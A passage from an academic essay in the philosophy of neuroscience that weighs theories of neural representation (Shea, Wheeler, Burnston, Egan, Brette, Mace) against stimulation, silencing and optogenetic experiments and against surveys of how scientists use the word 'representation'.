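On Shea's account, the producer of the genetic message is a whole episode of natural selection, and each descendant's development is a separate consumer. Shea compares this to a cable television signal that goes down a street to a decoder in every home. Wheeler would object to treating natural selection as a producer, which he refused to do, concluding that DNA codes for nothing. Planer (2016), in *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?*, objects that Shea uses "read" in two senses. He argues that what Shea means by reading does not take place during an individual's development at all, unlike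 gene expression, in which the cell's machinery acts on the genes step by step.

Shea's comparison gives a reason to believe in consumers without starting from content, because consumers help to explain why organisms suit their surroundings. But the comparison is weakened because, as Shea concedes, a water flea can encounter water with or without the chemical and respond to either, while each individual has only one set of genes to respond to. Brains are more like the chemical case, because the same midbrain receives different signals at different times. So Godfrey-Smith's question is easier to answer for neural signals, provided that scientists can identify something that responds to them.

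### Cells that respond to everything

In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston argues that a view he calls *algorithmic homuncularism* fails for some parts of the brain. On this view, each content in an algorithm has its own vehicle in a distinct part of the brain, and each step of the algorithm is a causal transition from one vehicle to another. Burnston finds a clear statement of the view in Shea's book.

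The problem starts with *mixed selectivity*, in which a single cell responds to several features of a task at once. In Hacohen and Vishne's toy example, each neuron's firing rate depends on two features, X and Y, so neither neuron is the vehicle for X. With hundreds of such cells, researchers look for patterns across the population, often using *principal component analysis*. This technique finds the combination of firing rates that accounts for the most variation in the data, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If X and Y vary independently and X varies more, the first component in the toy example is proportional to the sum of the two rates, which equals X, and both neurons contribute equally to that component.

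Burnston's main example is an experiment that Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Monkeys watched a field of moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the direction in which most of the dots were moving or the more common colour. They answered by looking to one side or the other. Most of the recorded prefrontal cells responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. The researchers used the first 12 principal components to find a direction of change in the whole population's activity for each of these four variables. Both motion and colour affected this activity on every trial, but only the cued one moved it steadily towards a choice.

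Shea describes this system as having one vehicle for the cue and another for the stimulus, which has two dimensions, motion and colour. Later processing turns these into a signal for the choice. Burnston asks why the system shouldn't be described as having one vehicle with three dimensions, or three vehicles. The same cells are involved throughout, and the population has a position along all four directions at every moment. He sees no stage at which the brain has represented the stimulus but not yet the choice, so he concludes that there is no fact about where one vehicle ends and the next begins.

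He finds the same pattern in research on how monkeys choose between rewards. In one model, separate cells in the orbitofrontal cortex represent the options and then pass their values to cells that represent the value of the chosen option. In 2015 Hunt and colleagues found that the apparent signal for chosen value disappeared once they took account of how fast activity built up across the region. Activity built up faster when the reward was larger, so the signal may have been a by-product of the decision rather than a step in it. In 2016 Rich and Wallis found that the activity switched back and forth between the values of the two options. When the values were close, it switched more often and the monkeys took longer to choose.

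These findings count against a neat sequence of stages, but the method of analysis cannot show that a system has no parts. Each principal component combines readings from everything the researcher measured. If an engineer applied the technique to voltages from all over van Gelder's digital governor, it would probably also mix together parts that were built separately. The mixed responses of single cells are better evidence, but they do not rule out a consumer elsewhere. A cell that added the two rates in the toy example would respond only to X, and the system that moves the monkey's eyes may likewise respond only to the population's position along the direction for choice. Wheeler could then treat the prefrontal population as the producer of that signal and the eye-movement system as its consumer. Burnston replies that cells with mixed responses are common in many other areas, so the division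 between areas may be no cleaner than the divisions within them, but studying one population cannot settle this.

Continuous reciprocal causation led Wheeler to give up representation wherever parts had no stable functions, but Burnston does not draw that conclusion. He thinks that a system has distinct vehicles for different contents if variations in those contents have distinct effects on how the system's activity develops, and these effects help it perform its task. Motion and colour meet this test in the monkeys, even though the same cells carry both. So he still holds that vehicles are real physical patterns, but drops the claim that they are separate parts that take turns. He allows that this may support realism only about representations closely tied to the environment and to action.

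### Content as a gloss

Egan is a realist about vehicles too, but not about content. Mace and Roskies (*Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*) report that her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) divides a computational explanation into two parts. The theory proper describes physical structures in the brain and the mathematical function they compute. The "intentional gloss", which scientists add for their own purposes, describes what those structures represent in the outside world.

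Suppose a person is reaching for a cup that is 30 cm to the right of her shoulder and 40 cm in front of it, and her hand is 10 cm to the right and 25 cm in front. Subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives (30 − 10, 40 − 25) = (20, 15), so the hand has to move 20 cm to the right and 15 cm forward. On Egan's view, a theory that describes a circuit as subtracting vectors has specified what the circuit computes. In a different animal, the same circuit could subtract quantities that have nothing to do with hands. The claim that one input represents the cup is a gloss, which connects the subtraction to what the scientist set out to explain.

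This would make the dispute about the frog much less urgent. A biologist interested in how frogs feed might say that the signal represents flies, while one studying the retina might say that it represents small dark moving things. Neither has to be mistaken, because the two glosses serve different purposes. Egan thinks a theory that uses content this way "incurs no explanatory debt", so philosophers need not find a natural relation that fixes what the signal is about.

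Mace and Roskies object that scientists cannot find the vehicles without the gloss. Scientists look for activity that correlates with something they suspect the brain represents, such as a cue or a movement, and provisionally treat that activity as the vehicle. Further experiments may change their view of the content, and then of the vehicle. They may decide, for example, that the timing of impulses matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a population rather than a cell. If assigning content is so closely involved in identifying vehicles, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to place it outside the theory. They suspect that Egan's position is unstable, because either vehicles depend on the scientist's purposes as much as content does, a view they attribute to Cao (2022), or both are real.

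Egan could answer that what we use to find something need not be part of it. An astronomer may find the star Rigel by looking for Orion's left foot, but theories of stars do not mention Orion. The comparison works only if vehicles, like stars, have boundaries that do not depend on how we look for them. Burnston's definition suggests that some may not, since it distinguishes vehicles by their connection with features of the task. If a researcher described the monkeys' task without mentioning colour, she would have no reason to pick out the pattern for colour from the other patterns in the same cells.

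Wheeler's conditions have this problem too. To apply them, a scientist has to identify something that passes between a producer and a consumer, and Wheeler made the division into subsystems depend partly on its usefulness. A pragmatist would say the division is useful relative to a question, so the same activity might be a representation in one explanation but not in another. A realist has to show that one division captures what the brain itself responds to, and recordings alone cannot show this.

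## Laboratory tests of whether the brain uses a signal, 1990 to 2026

Recordings can show that neural activity varies with something in the world, but not that another part of the brain uses that variation. To find out, neuroscientists have to change the activity and see what else changes. Since 1990 they have done this by passing small currents through clusters of cells or silencing them with drugs, and more recently by switching on chosen cells with light. Their results are some of the best evidence about whether neural signals have consumers, although they were not testing Wheeler's conditions.

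### What an experimenter can decode

To *decode* a variable from neural activity is to work out its value from a recording. For example, a researcher might show a volunteer hundreds of pictures of faces and houses in a brain scanner, train a program on most of the scans, and test whether it can tell from the remaining scans which kind of picture the volunteer was looking at. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that the program's success would not show that the scanned region represents the difference between faces and houses. They call the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum". *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* raises four conceptual challenges to this inference.

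However, the program and the rest of the brain are different receivers. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, distinguish the "experimenter-as-receiver" from the "cortex-as-receiver" and argue that much research considers only the experimenter. For instance, a scanner usually measures the oxygen in the blood. A scientist can infer from this roughly where neurons are active without supposing that other neurons use the oxygen level.

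Even a perfect recording of every cell can contain information in a form that later cells can't use. Suppose that two cells are each either active or silent, and that food is present when exactly one of them is active and absent otherwise. A computer could easily tell from the two cells whether there is food. But suppose a later cell gives their activity the weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and fires if the total is greater than a threshold t. To signal food, it must fire when either cell is active alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t, but not when both are active, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. It must also stay silent when neither is active, so t ≥ 0. No weights meet all these conditions, because if t is at least 0, two numbers greater than t add up to more than t.

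Neuroscientists often look for information that is *linearly decodable*, which means that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that this is only a rough guide to what the brain can use. Single neurons can do more than add, and each connects to only some of the others. The eye's output also contains the information needed to recognise a cat, and later stages of the visual system extract it even though no weighted sum can. Whether a format is usable therefore depends on the system that uses it.

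Research on hearing shows how a decodable signal can mislead. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by the difference in loudness between the two ears. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, recounts that for several decades researchers thought that cells in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, signalled this difference by their firing rates. The rates they recorded did vary with it, but in 2018 Franken and colleagues found that the recordings had come from interneurons, not from the principal cells that project to other areas. Experimenters had missed the principal cells because those cells fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side. The interneurons may still affect their neighbours, so their activity could have a consumer nearby, but the rest of the auditory system did not receive it.

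### Brette against the neural code

Romain Brette blames the idea of a neural code for mistakes like this. His first complaint in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) is that what a response means depends on details of the experiment that can't be determined from the response alone. For example, a visual cell might fire 20 times a second both for an upright bar in dim light and for a tilted bar in bright light. An experimenter who keeps the light constant can read the angle of the bar from the firing rate, but the rest of the brain can't unless it has some other way to take account of the light.

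He also argues that a code carries information only by reference to things whose meaning someone already knows. The experimenter knows what she put on the screen, but the animal can't check its neurons against the screen because it has no other access to it. In a comment on the article, Robert Mirski and Mark Bickhard add that an encoding always needs an interpreter who already represents both the code and the thing encoded, which leads to an infinite regress of inner interpreters.

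This is a fair objection to saying that the brain decodes its own activity as a scientist does. It is less damaging to Wheeler, because the motor circuit in the simplified frog turns the animal without translating the signal back into a fact about bugs. He could replace "decodes" with "uses" when describing what a subsystem does with information, without weakening his argument.

According to Brette, another commentator, Bjorn Merker, wanted to reserve the word "code" for a rule-governed correspondence between two domains in which other assignments would also have worked. His example is the genetic code. This definition is close to Wheeler's arbitrariness condition. By Merker's standard, a correlation between a cell's firing and a stimulus is not enough to count as a code, because it does not show that a different pattern of firing could have done the same job.

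Brette's main objection to the language of coding is that it suggests a one-way causal chain, in which the world acts on an encoder, the encoder on a decoder, and the decoder on behaviour. In a brain, he says, the parts affect one another in loops, and the whole brain is in a loop with its surroundings. This resembles van Gelder's argument about the steam-engine governor, but Brette goes further and denies that the parts of a brain have coding functions at all.

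Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply that biologists assign functions to parts all the time. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, although the goals these functions serve may be the whole animal's. They also mention the causal-role functions that Wheeler relies on, which do not depend on goals. They argue that each pair of elements in a loop can still have a straightforward encoding and decoding relationship. Engineers routinely approximate continuous, circular systems by calculating one small step after another.

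Brette answers with the example of three gears that each touch the other two. Any two would turn together, but all three are stuck, because touching gears must turn in opposite directions and three gears can't all turn opposite to one another. Someone who tested the gears in pairs would never discover the problem. His other example is a car park with 10 spaces for 12 employees. An experiment would confirm that an employee who arrives earlier finds a space, but if all 12 arrived earlier, two would still have nowhere to park.

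These examples show that an experiment on one link can give a false idea of the whole system, but not that the parts lack functions. To explain why the gears are stuck, we still have to say what each one does to its neighbours, and Brette accepts that components have roles. His view is therefore compatible with producers and consumers, as long as researchers identify them from the organisation of the whole system. Wheeler's requirement of communicating subsystems imposes the same condition.

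Some of Brette's critics had observed that electrical stimulation of the visual cortex biases what an animal sees. Brette replies that nobody doubts that neural activity has effects, and that this alone does not support the coding picture. To show more than that, an experiment has to produce an effect that fits what the activity supposedly represents.

### Adding a signal about motion

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns area MT, or V5, a region of the monkey's visual cortex. Its cells lie in clusters that fire more when something moves in one direction, called their preferred direction, and less when it moves in the opposite direction. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015) describes how Salzman and colleagues had rhesus monkeys watch a field of moving dots and judge the overall direction. The monkeys answered by looking at one of the response targets and received a drink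 if they were right. The researchers first found a cluster's preferred direction, then passed a weak current through the cluster on half of the trials. In 1990 they reported that the current biased the monkeys' answers towards that direction.

The dots make it possible to say how large such a bias is. On each trial only some of them move together, and the others appear at random. Let C be the percentage that move together, counted as positive in the cluster's preferred direction and negative in the opposite one. A simple model of the probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction is

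P = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C + s)))

where k measures how sensitive the monkey is to the motion and s is the effect of the current. With the invented values k = 0.1 and s = 10, a monkey that saw only random dots would report the preferred direction on 50% of trials without the current and 73% with it. The current would be worth as much as having 10% of the dots move in that direction, and 10% of the dots moving the other way would cancel it.

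So some later stage of processing treats the cluster's activity as it would treat motion in a particular direction. If the current had merely disturbed the monkey, its answers should have become more random instead of shifting towards the preferred direction of the cells at that site. Baker and colleagues draw a similar contrast for the frog. A stroke might affect how it strikes, but not because of anything the damaged cells represented, whereas stimulating the right neurons might make it strike at a worm that wasn't there.

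The experiment shows that the activity reaches whatever chooses the eye movement, but it does not identify this consumer, the route the activity takes to it, or the number of stages in between. A changed answer also does not prove that the monkey saw the dots differently.

Later studies found that the brain does not use all the MT cells that an experimenter could use. Most of these cells also respond to depth, which they detect through *binocular disparity*, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (2004) reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging direction, not depth. In two of the monkeys, the current strongly biased the answers at sites with no preference for depth, but had little or no effect at sites with a clear preference. Differences in how well the cells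 distinguished directions did not account for this. These two monkeys seem to have relied mainly on the sites with no depth preference, although a scientist could have decoded the direction from both kinds.

The brain does use the cells that respond to depth in some tasks. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* (2013), two monkeys judged which way a cylinder was rotating. The cylinder consisted of two transparent surfaces of dots that moved in opposite directions, so the answer depended on which surface was in front. Stimulating V5/MT neurons shifted the monkeys' answers as if the experimenters had added dots moving in a particular direction at a particular depth. The brain therefore used the neurons' combined signal for direction and depth when the task required it.

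Stimulating one site can bias different decisions in different directions. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* (2022) describes a site in MSTd, another visual area that processes motion, whose cells preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward movement. A current of 20 or 40 microamperes made the monkey report clockwise rotation more often in one task and rightward movement more often in the other. If the site's activity is a single vehicle, its effect depends on what the monkey is trying to judge. Wheeler could say that the task changes which consumer uses the signal or how that consumer responds, but he can't treat a signal's effect in one experiment as its fixed role in the brain.

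### Removing a signal about a decision

Stimulation can show that neural activity affects behavior, but to find out whether the brain needs that activity, researchers have to remove it. Katz and colleagues did this in 2016 in MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. LIP activity closely resembles a decision in progress, since it builds up as evidence for one answer accumulates, and its fluctuations are closely related to the monkey's later choice. Fluctuations in MT are only weakly related to the choice, so decoding alone would suggest that LIP matters more.

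The researchers injected a drug that temporarily silenced either MT or LIP. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at the task, but silencing LIP did not measurably change their performance, even though the drug had silenced the clusters whose activity followed the decision most closely. Silencing LIP did affect which target the monkeys picked when they were free to look at either one, so the drug was working. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision signals in LIP are probably not critical for judging the motion and may reflect some secondary process.

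This is strong evidence against the decoder's dictum, but it does not show that nothing used the signal. Another area could have been carrying the same information all along, just as a pilot who normally reads two altimeters can land safely with one covered. The lack of an effect was stable over trials and sessions, which makes gradual compensation unlikely but does not rule out this kind of redundancy.

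The result may also depend on which job the experiment tests. In 2019 Zhou and Freedman silenced the same part of the brain, and the monkeys did make worse decisions. Their decisions were impaired more when the stimulus was in the part of the visual field affected by the drug than when the response targets were there. Zhou and Freedman concluded that the region contributes more to evaluating what the monkey sees than to planning where it will look. So an element can have a consumer for one purpose and be dispensable for another, which Wheeler's definition of arbitrariness also allows.

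Researchers who look for the physical traces of memories combine both kinds of test. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, lists the criteria they commonly apply to a candidate vehicle. The pattern must correlate with what it is supposedly about, weakening it must reduce the relevant behaviour, recreating it must produce that behaviour, and the hypothesis must fit the other available data. By these standards, MT is a good candidate for carrying information about motion. So is the fusiform face area, a human brain region that responds strongly to faces. Baker and colleagues report that stimulating it produces face-like experiences and that damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

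### Switching on a place

Place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, are harder to test with a current because neighbouring cells may respond to quite different places. Robinson and colleagues (2020) solved this with a microscope that could record from cells in the mouse hippocampus and activate chosen ones with light. The mice ran through a virtual environment and learned to lick for a reward at one location. Activating a small number of place cells for locations that mattered to the task was enough to bias the animals' behaviour. For example, activating cells for the rewarded location could make a mouse lick elsewhere as though it had arrived there.

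The experiment answers the doubt that place cells merely reflect decisions another part of the brain makes. At least in this task, something responds to their activity in a way that suits the location they usually signal. The mouse was not at that location, so the activity guided its behaviour without the usual cause.

The mouse's behavior does not show that its brain uses the cells as a map. A mouse that had simply learned to lick whenever a certain group of cells was active would behave the same way, even if its brain made no use of the relations between place cells. To test whether the brain responds to those relations, as Shea's account requires, an experimenter would have to change how readily the cell for one place activates the cell for another, without changing any cell's preferred location, and see whether the animal chose a different route.

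### Training a random set of neurons

An experiment on smell bears more directly on arbitrariness. Cells in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, seem to receive a roughly random mixture of inputs from the nose. If so, a cell's position does not indicate whether a smell is good or bad, and the animal has to learn this from experience. Choi and colleagues (2011) tested this by giving mice a light-sensitive protein in a small, arbitrarily chosen set of piriform cells, so that light would activate those cells with no smell present. At first, the activity had no particular significance for the mice. After the researchers paired it with an electric shock, the light made the mice flee, and after they paired it with a reward, the mice responded to the light as if expecting a reward. The mice could also learn to respond differently to two sets of cells.

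Choi and colleagues were studying how the brain gives significance to smells, not testing Wheeler's condition. Their experiment most obviously shows that the same kind of activity could have had opposite effects, which is the arbitrariness Godfrey-Smith requires. It also bears on Wheeler's different question of what else could have produced the same effect. The cells that happened to take up the protein would have differed from one mouse to the next, yet activating them came to trigger flight in each. Many sets of cells could therefore do this job, and these qualified because their activity had been a reliable sign of a shock and the rest of the brain had learned to respond to it.

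An animal can't be trained to straighten its elbow by contracting its biceps, because a muscle's effect depends on where it attaches to the bone. Training can, however, change which behavior the piriform cells trigger. This fits the suggestion that the connections between neurons are adapters, like the transfer RNA in a cell.

There are two reasons for caution. The cells still had to be neurons in a region with outputs that could learn, so their physical properties had some relevance. The mice also needed training, so the result's bearing on Wheeler's view depends on whether his phrase "organized and exploited in the right way" covers changes due to learning. If it does, the cells pass his test easily. If it covers only the brain as it is at the moment, perhaps just one set of cells will do after training, and the experiment no longer supports him. The broader reading seems reasonable here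 because learning does not add a new kind of mechanism to the mouse, but the experiment doesn't show which reading is right.

It is also unclear what the trained activity represents, if anything. No odour was present during training, so the activity was paired only with the shock. "A shock is coming" describes its content better than the name of any odour does.

### What scientists mean by the word

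In a survey published in 2017, Oscar Vilarroya asked researchers what a representation is. He chose authors from two fields that use the word constantly, research on place cells and research that decodes patterns from brain scans. He found no clear and generally accepted definition against which philosophers could check their conditions. He used the replies and a literature review to list properties that a neural representation seems to need.

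Luis Favela and Edouard Machery conducted a larger study in 2023, with 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers from several countries. They read short scenarios about a brain's response to a stimulus and judged various descriptions of the response, including that it represented the stimulus, that it was about the stimulus and that it carried information about the stimulus. The disciplines differed little. Participants in general seemed unsure which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and they preferred causal descriptions.

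These answers make it harder for Wheeler to defend his conditions by appealing to how scientists use the word "representation". They don't show that brains lack representations, because how people use a word doesn't settle that question. Wheeler's conditions are better understood as a proposal about which states should be called representations, and their value depends on whether they pick out something that helps to explain behaviour.

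Baker and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from using the word "representation" for different purposes. Some researchers apply it to any internal state that carries information, so by their definition a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This usage is common in machine learning, where the activity inside an artificial network counts as a representation of its input, and researchers can study the activity's mathematical properties without asking what the network does with it. Others also require the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. A third group reserves the word for states that actually affect later processing or behaviour.

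Each usage has advantages. To let a paralysed patient control a robotic arm, an engineer needs neural activity from which she can decode the intended movement, whether or not the patient's brain currently uses that activity. The strictest usage also leaves out some states that matter for learning. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound can do almost nothing with it at first, but it may become useful as she learns the language.

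But it is hard to explain errors without considering how the brain actually uses a signal. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that distort where things appear. She reaches to the wrong side of a cup, even though the signals in her visual system carry as much information about its position as before. The mistake lies in how the rest of her brain uses those signals, so we can't find it by measuring the information. The rewired frog that snaps at the mirror image of a fly makes a similar mistake.

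Baker and colleagues also informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference. They asked which of the three ideas the visitors had in mind when thinking about representations, and which one they relied on in their publications. Some claimed less in print than they believed, and nobody claimed more. Visitors to a poster on this topic are hardly typical, though. Brette would also probably reply that authors still imply the stronger idea whenever they write that the brain "reads" a code.

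Baker and colleagues think that because so many notions of representation are useful, it matters much less which states *really* are representations. That seems right as long as the question is about the word. But they accept that one can still ask whether the brain has the structure that a particular theory describes. Wheeler describes a structure with producers and consumers, and the experiments on MT and LIP are relevant to whether the brain has it, whatever we call the signals.

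Their account of the consumer is looser than his. They define a representation's user as whatever process it feeds into that performs the task in question. The user may be a part of the brain, the whole animal or even an outsider, such as a bird that pretends to be injured and so exploits a predator's representation of it as easy prey. This definition makes users easy to find, and by itself it would count the kidneys as users of vasopressin. It helps scientists find where to look for use, but it leaves open Butlin's question of when a response is more than a reaction.

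To make the evidence easier to compare, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate several claims that people often conflate when they say a neural response "represents" a feature. The response may be sensitive to the feature, so that it changes when the feature does. It may be specific to that feature, and it may be invariant, staying the same when other features change. It may also be functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. These distinctions are useful because, as the LIP experiments show, a response can be highly sensitive to a decision without being needed for it. Only the functional claim concerns a consumer, and decoding can't establish it.

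### Finding the same vehicle twice

All these criteria assume that scientists can tell when they are dealing with the same neural state again. Mace doubts that they can in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. She argues against the view, which she attributes to Shea, Egan and Burnston, that vehicles are real even if content depends partly on a scientist's purposes. People usually believe that something is real, and not a by-product of one instrument, because it can be found again at other times and with other tools. For a vehicle, this means finding the same pattern in another brain or experiment, and it is unclear what would make two patterns the same.

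Mace's main example is the *engram*, the change in the brain that stores a particular memory. Researchers can label cells that are active in a mouse while it learns something, then reactivate them later to produce the behaviour that goes with the memory. Mace identifies two problems in saying what they have found. First, the vehicle has no clear boundary. If a second experiment labels a few more cells, it may have given a better picture of the same engram or picked out a different one, and the limits often depend only on the precision of the equipment. Second, the vehicle could be the group of cells, the connections between them or molecules inside them, and reactivating the cells affects all three at once.

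The same uncertainty applies to simple electrical signals, where the vehicle might be a cell's firing rate or the exact timing of its impulses. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, argues that the answer depends on which of the two plays a causal role in the activity of other neurons. He thinks researchers have been wrong to test this by checking which one varies with the stimulus, since an outside observer may find that both do.

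In practice, neuroscientists ignore some detail, which Mace calls *coarse-graining*. For example, they average the activity of many cells, or describe an engram by the percentage of cells in a region that were active. Readers also ignore detail when they recognise the word "cat" in different typefaces, but they know which differences don't matter, and nobody yet knows this for neurons. Two mice might each have 10% of the cells in a region active and have nothing else in common. Mace thinks coarse-graining is good scientific practice, but that it may group unlike vehicles together or discard details that the brain relies on.

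Wheeler's account suggests that scientists should compare vehicles by what their consumers do with them and treat anatomical resemblance only as a clue. Biologists group the codons UCA and AGU by how the cell's machinery treats them, not by their letters. Similarly, the trained cells in two of Choi's mice could count as one type of vehicle because each mouse's brain responds to its own trained cells by making the mouse flee.

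Mace agrees that function is one of the main tools for identifying vehicles, but points out that scientists also rely on similarities in structure and location to decide that two patterns have the same function. They need these similarities because their interventions are too crude to settle the question alone. A current in MT changes the rate and timing of many cells' firing at once, so it can't show which of these properties the consumer responds to. An experimenter could deliver the same number of pulses evenly or in bursts and see whether the monkey's answers changed, which would at least separate one property from another. Mace doubts that anyone could hold everything else in a brain constant for long enough to separate them all.

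She takes this as a reason to be pragmatic about vehicles as well as content, and says that the brain's causal organisation provides much of the real explanation, while talk of representation connects it with the world outside. But she also describes both of her problems as gaps in scientists' knowledge. Codons already existed before anyone worked out how cells read RNA, when it was equally unclear which features of the molecule mattered.
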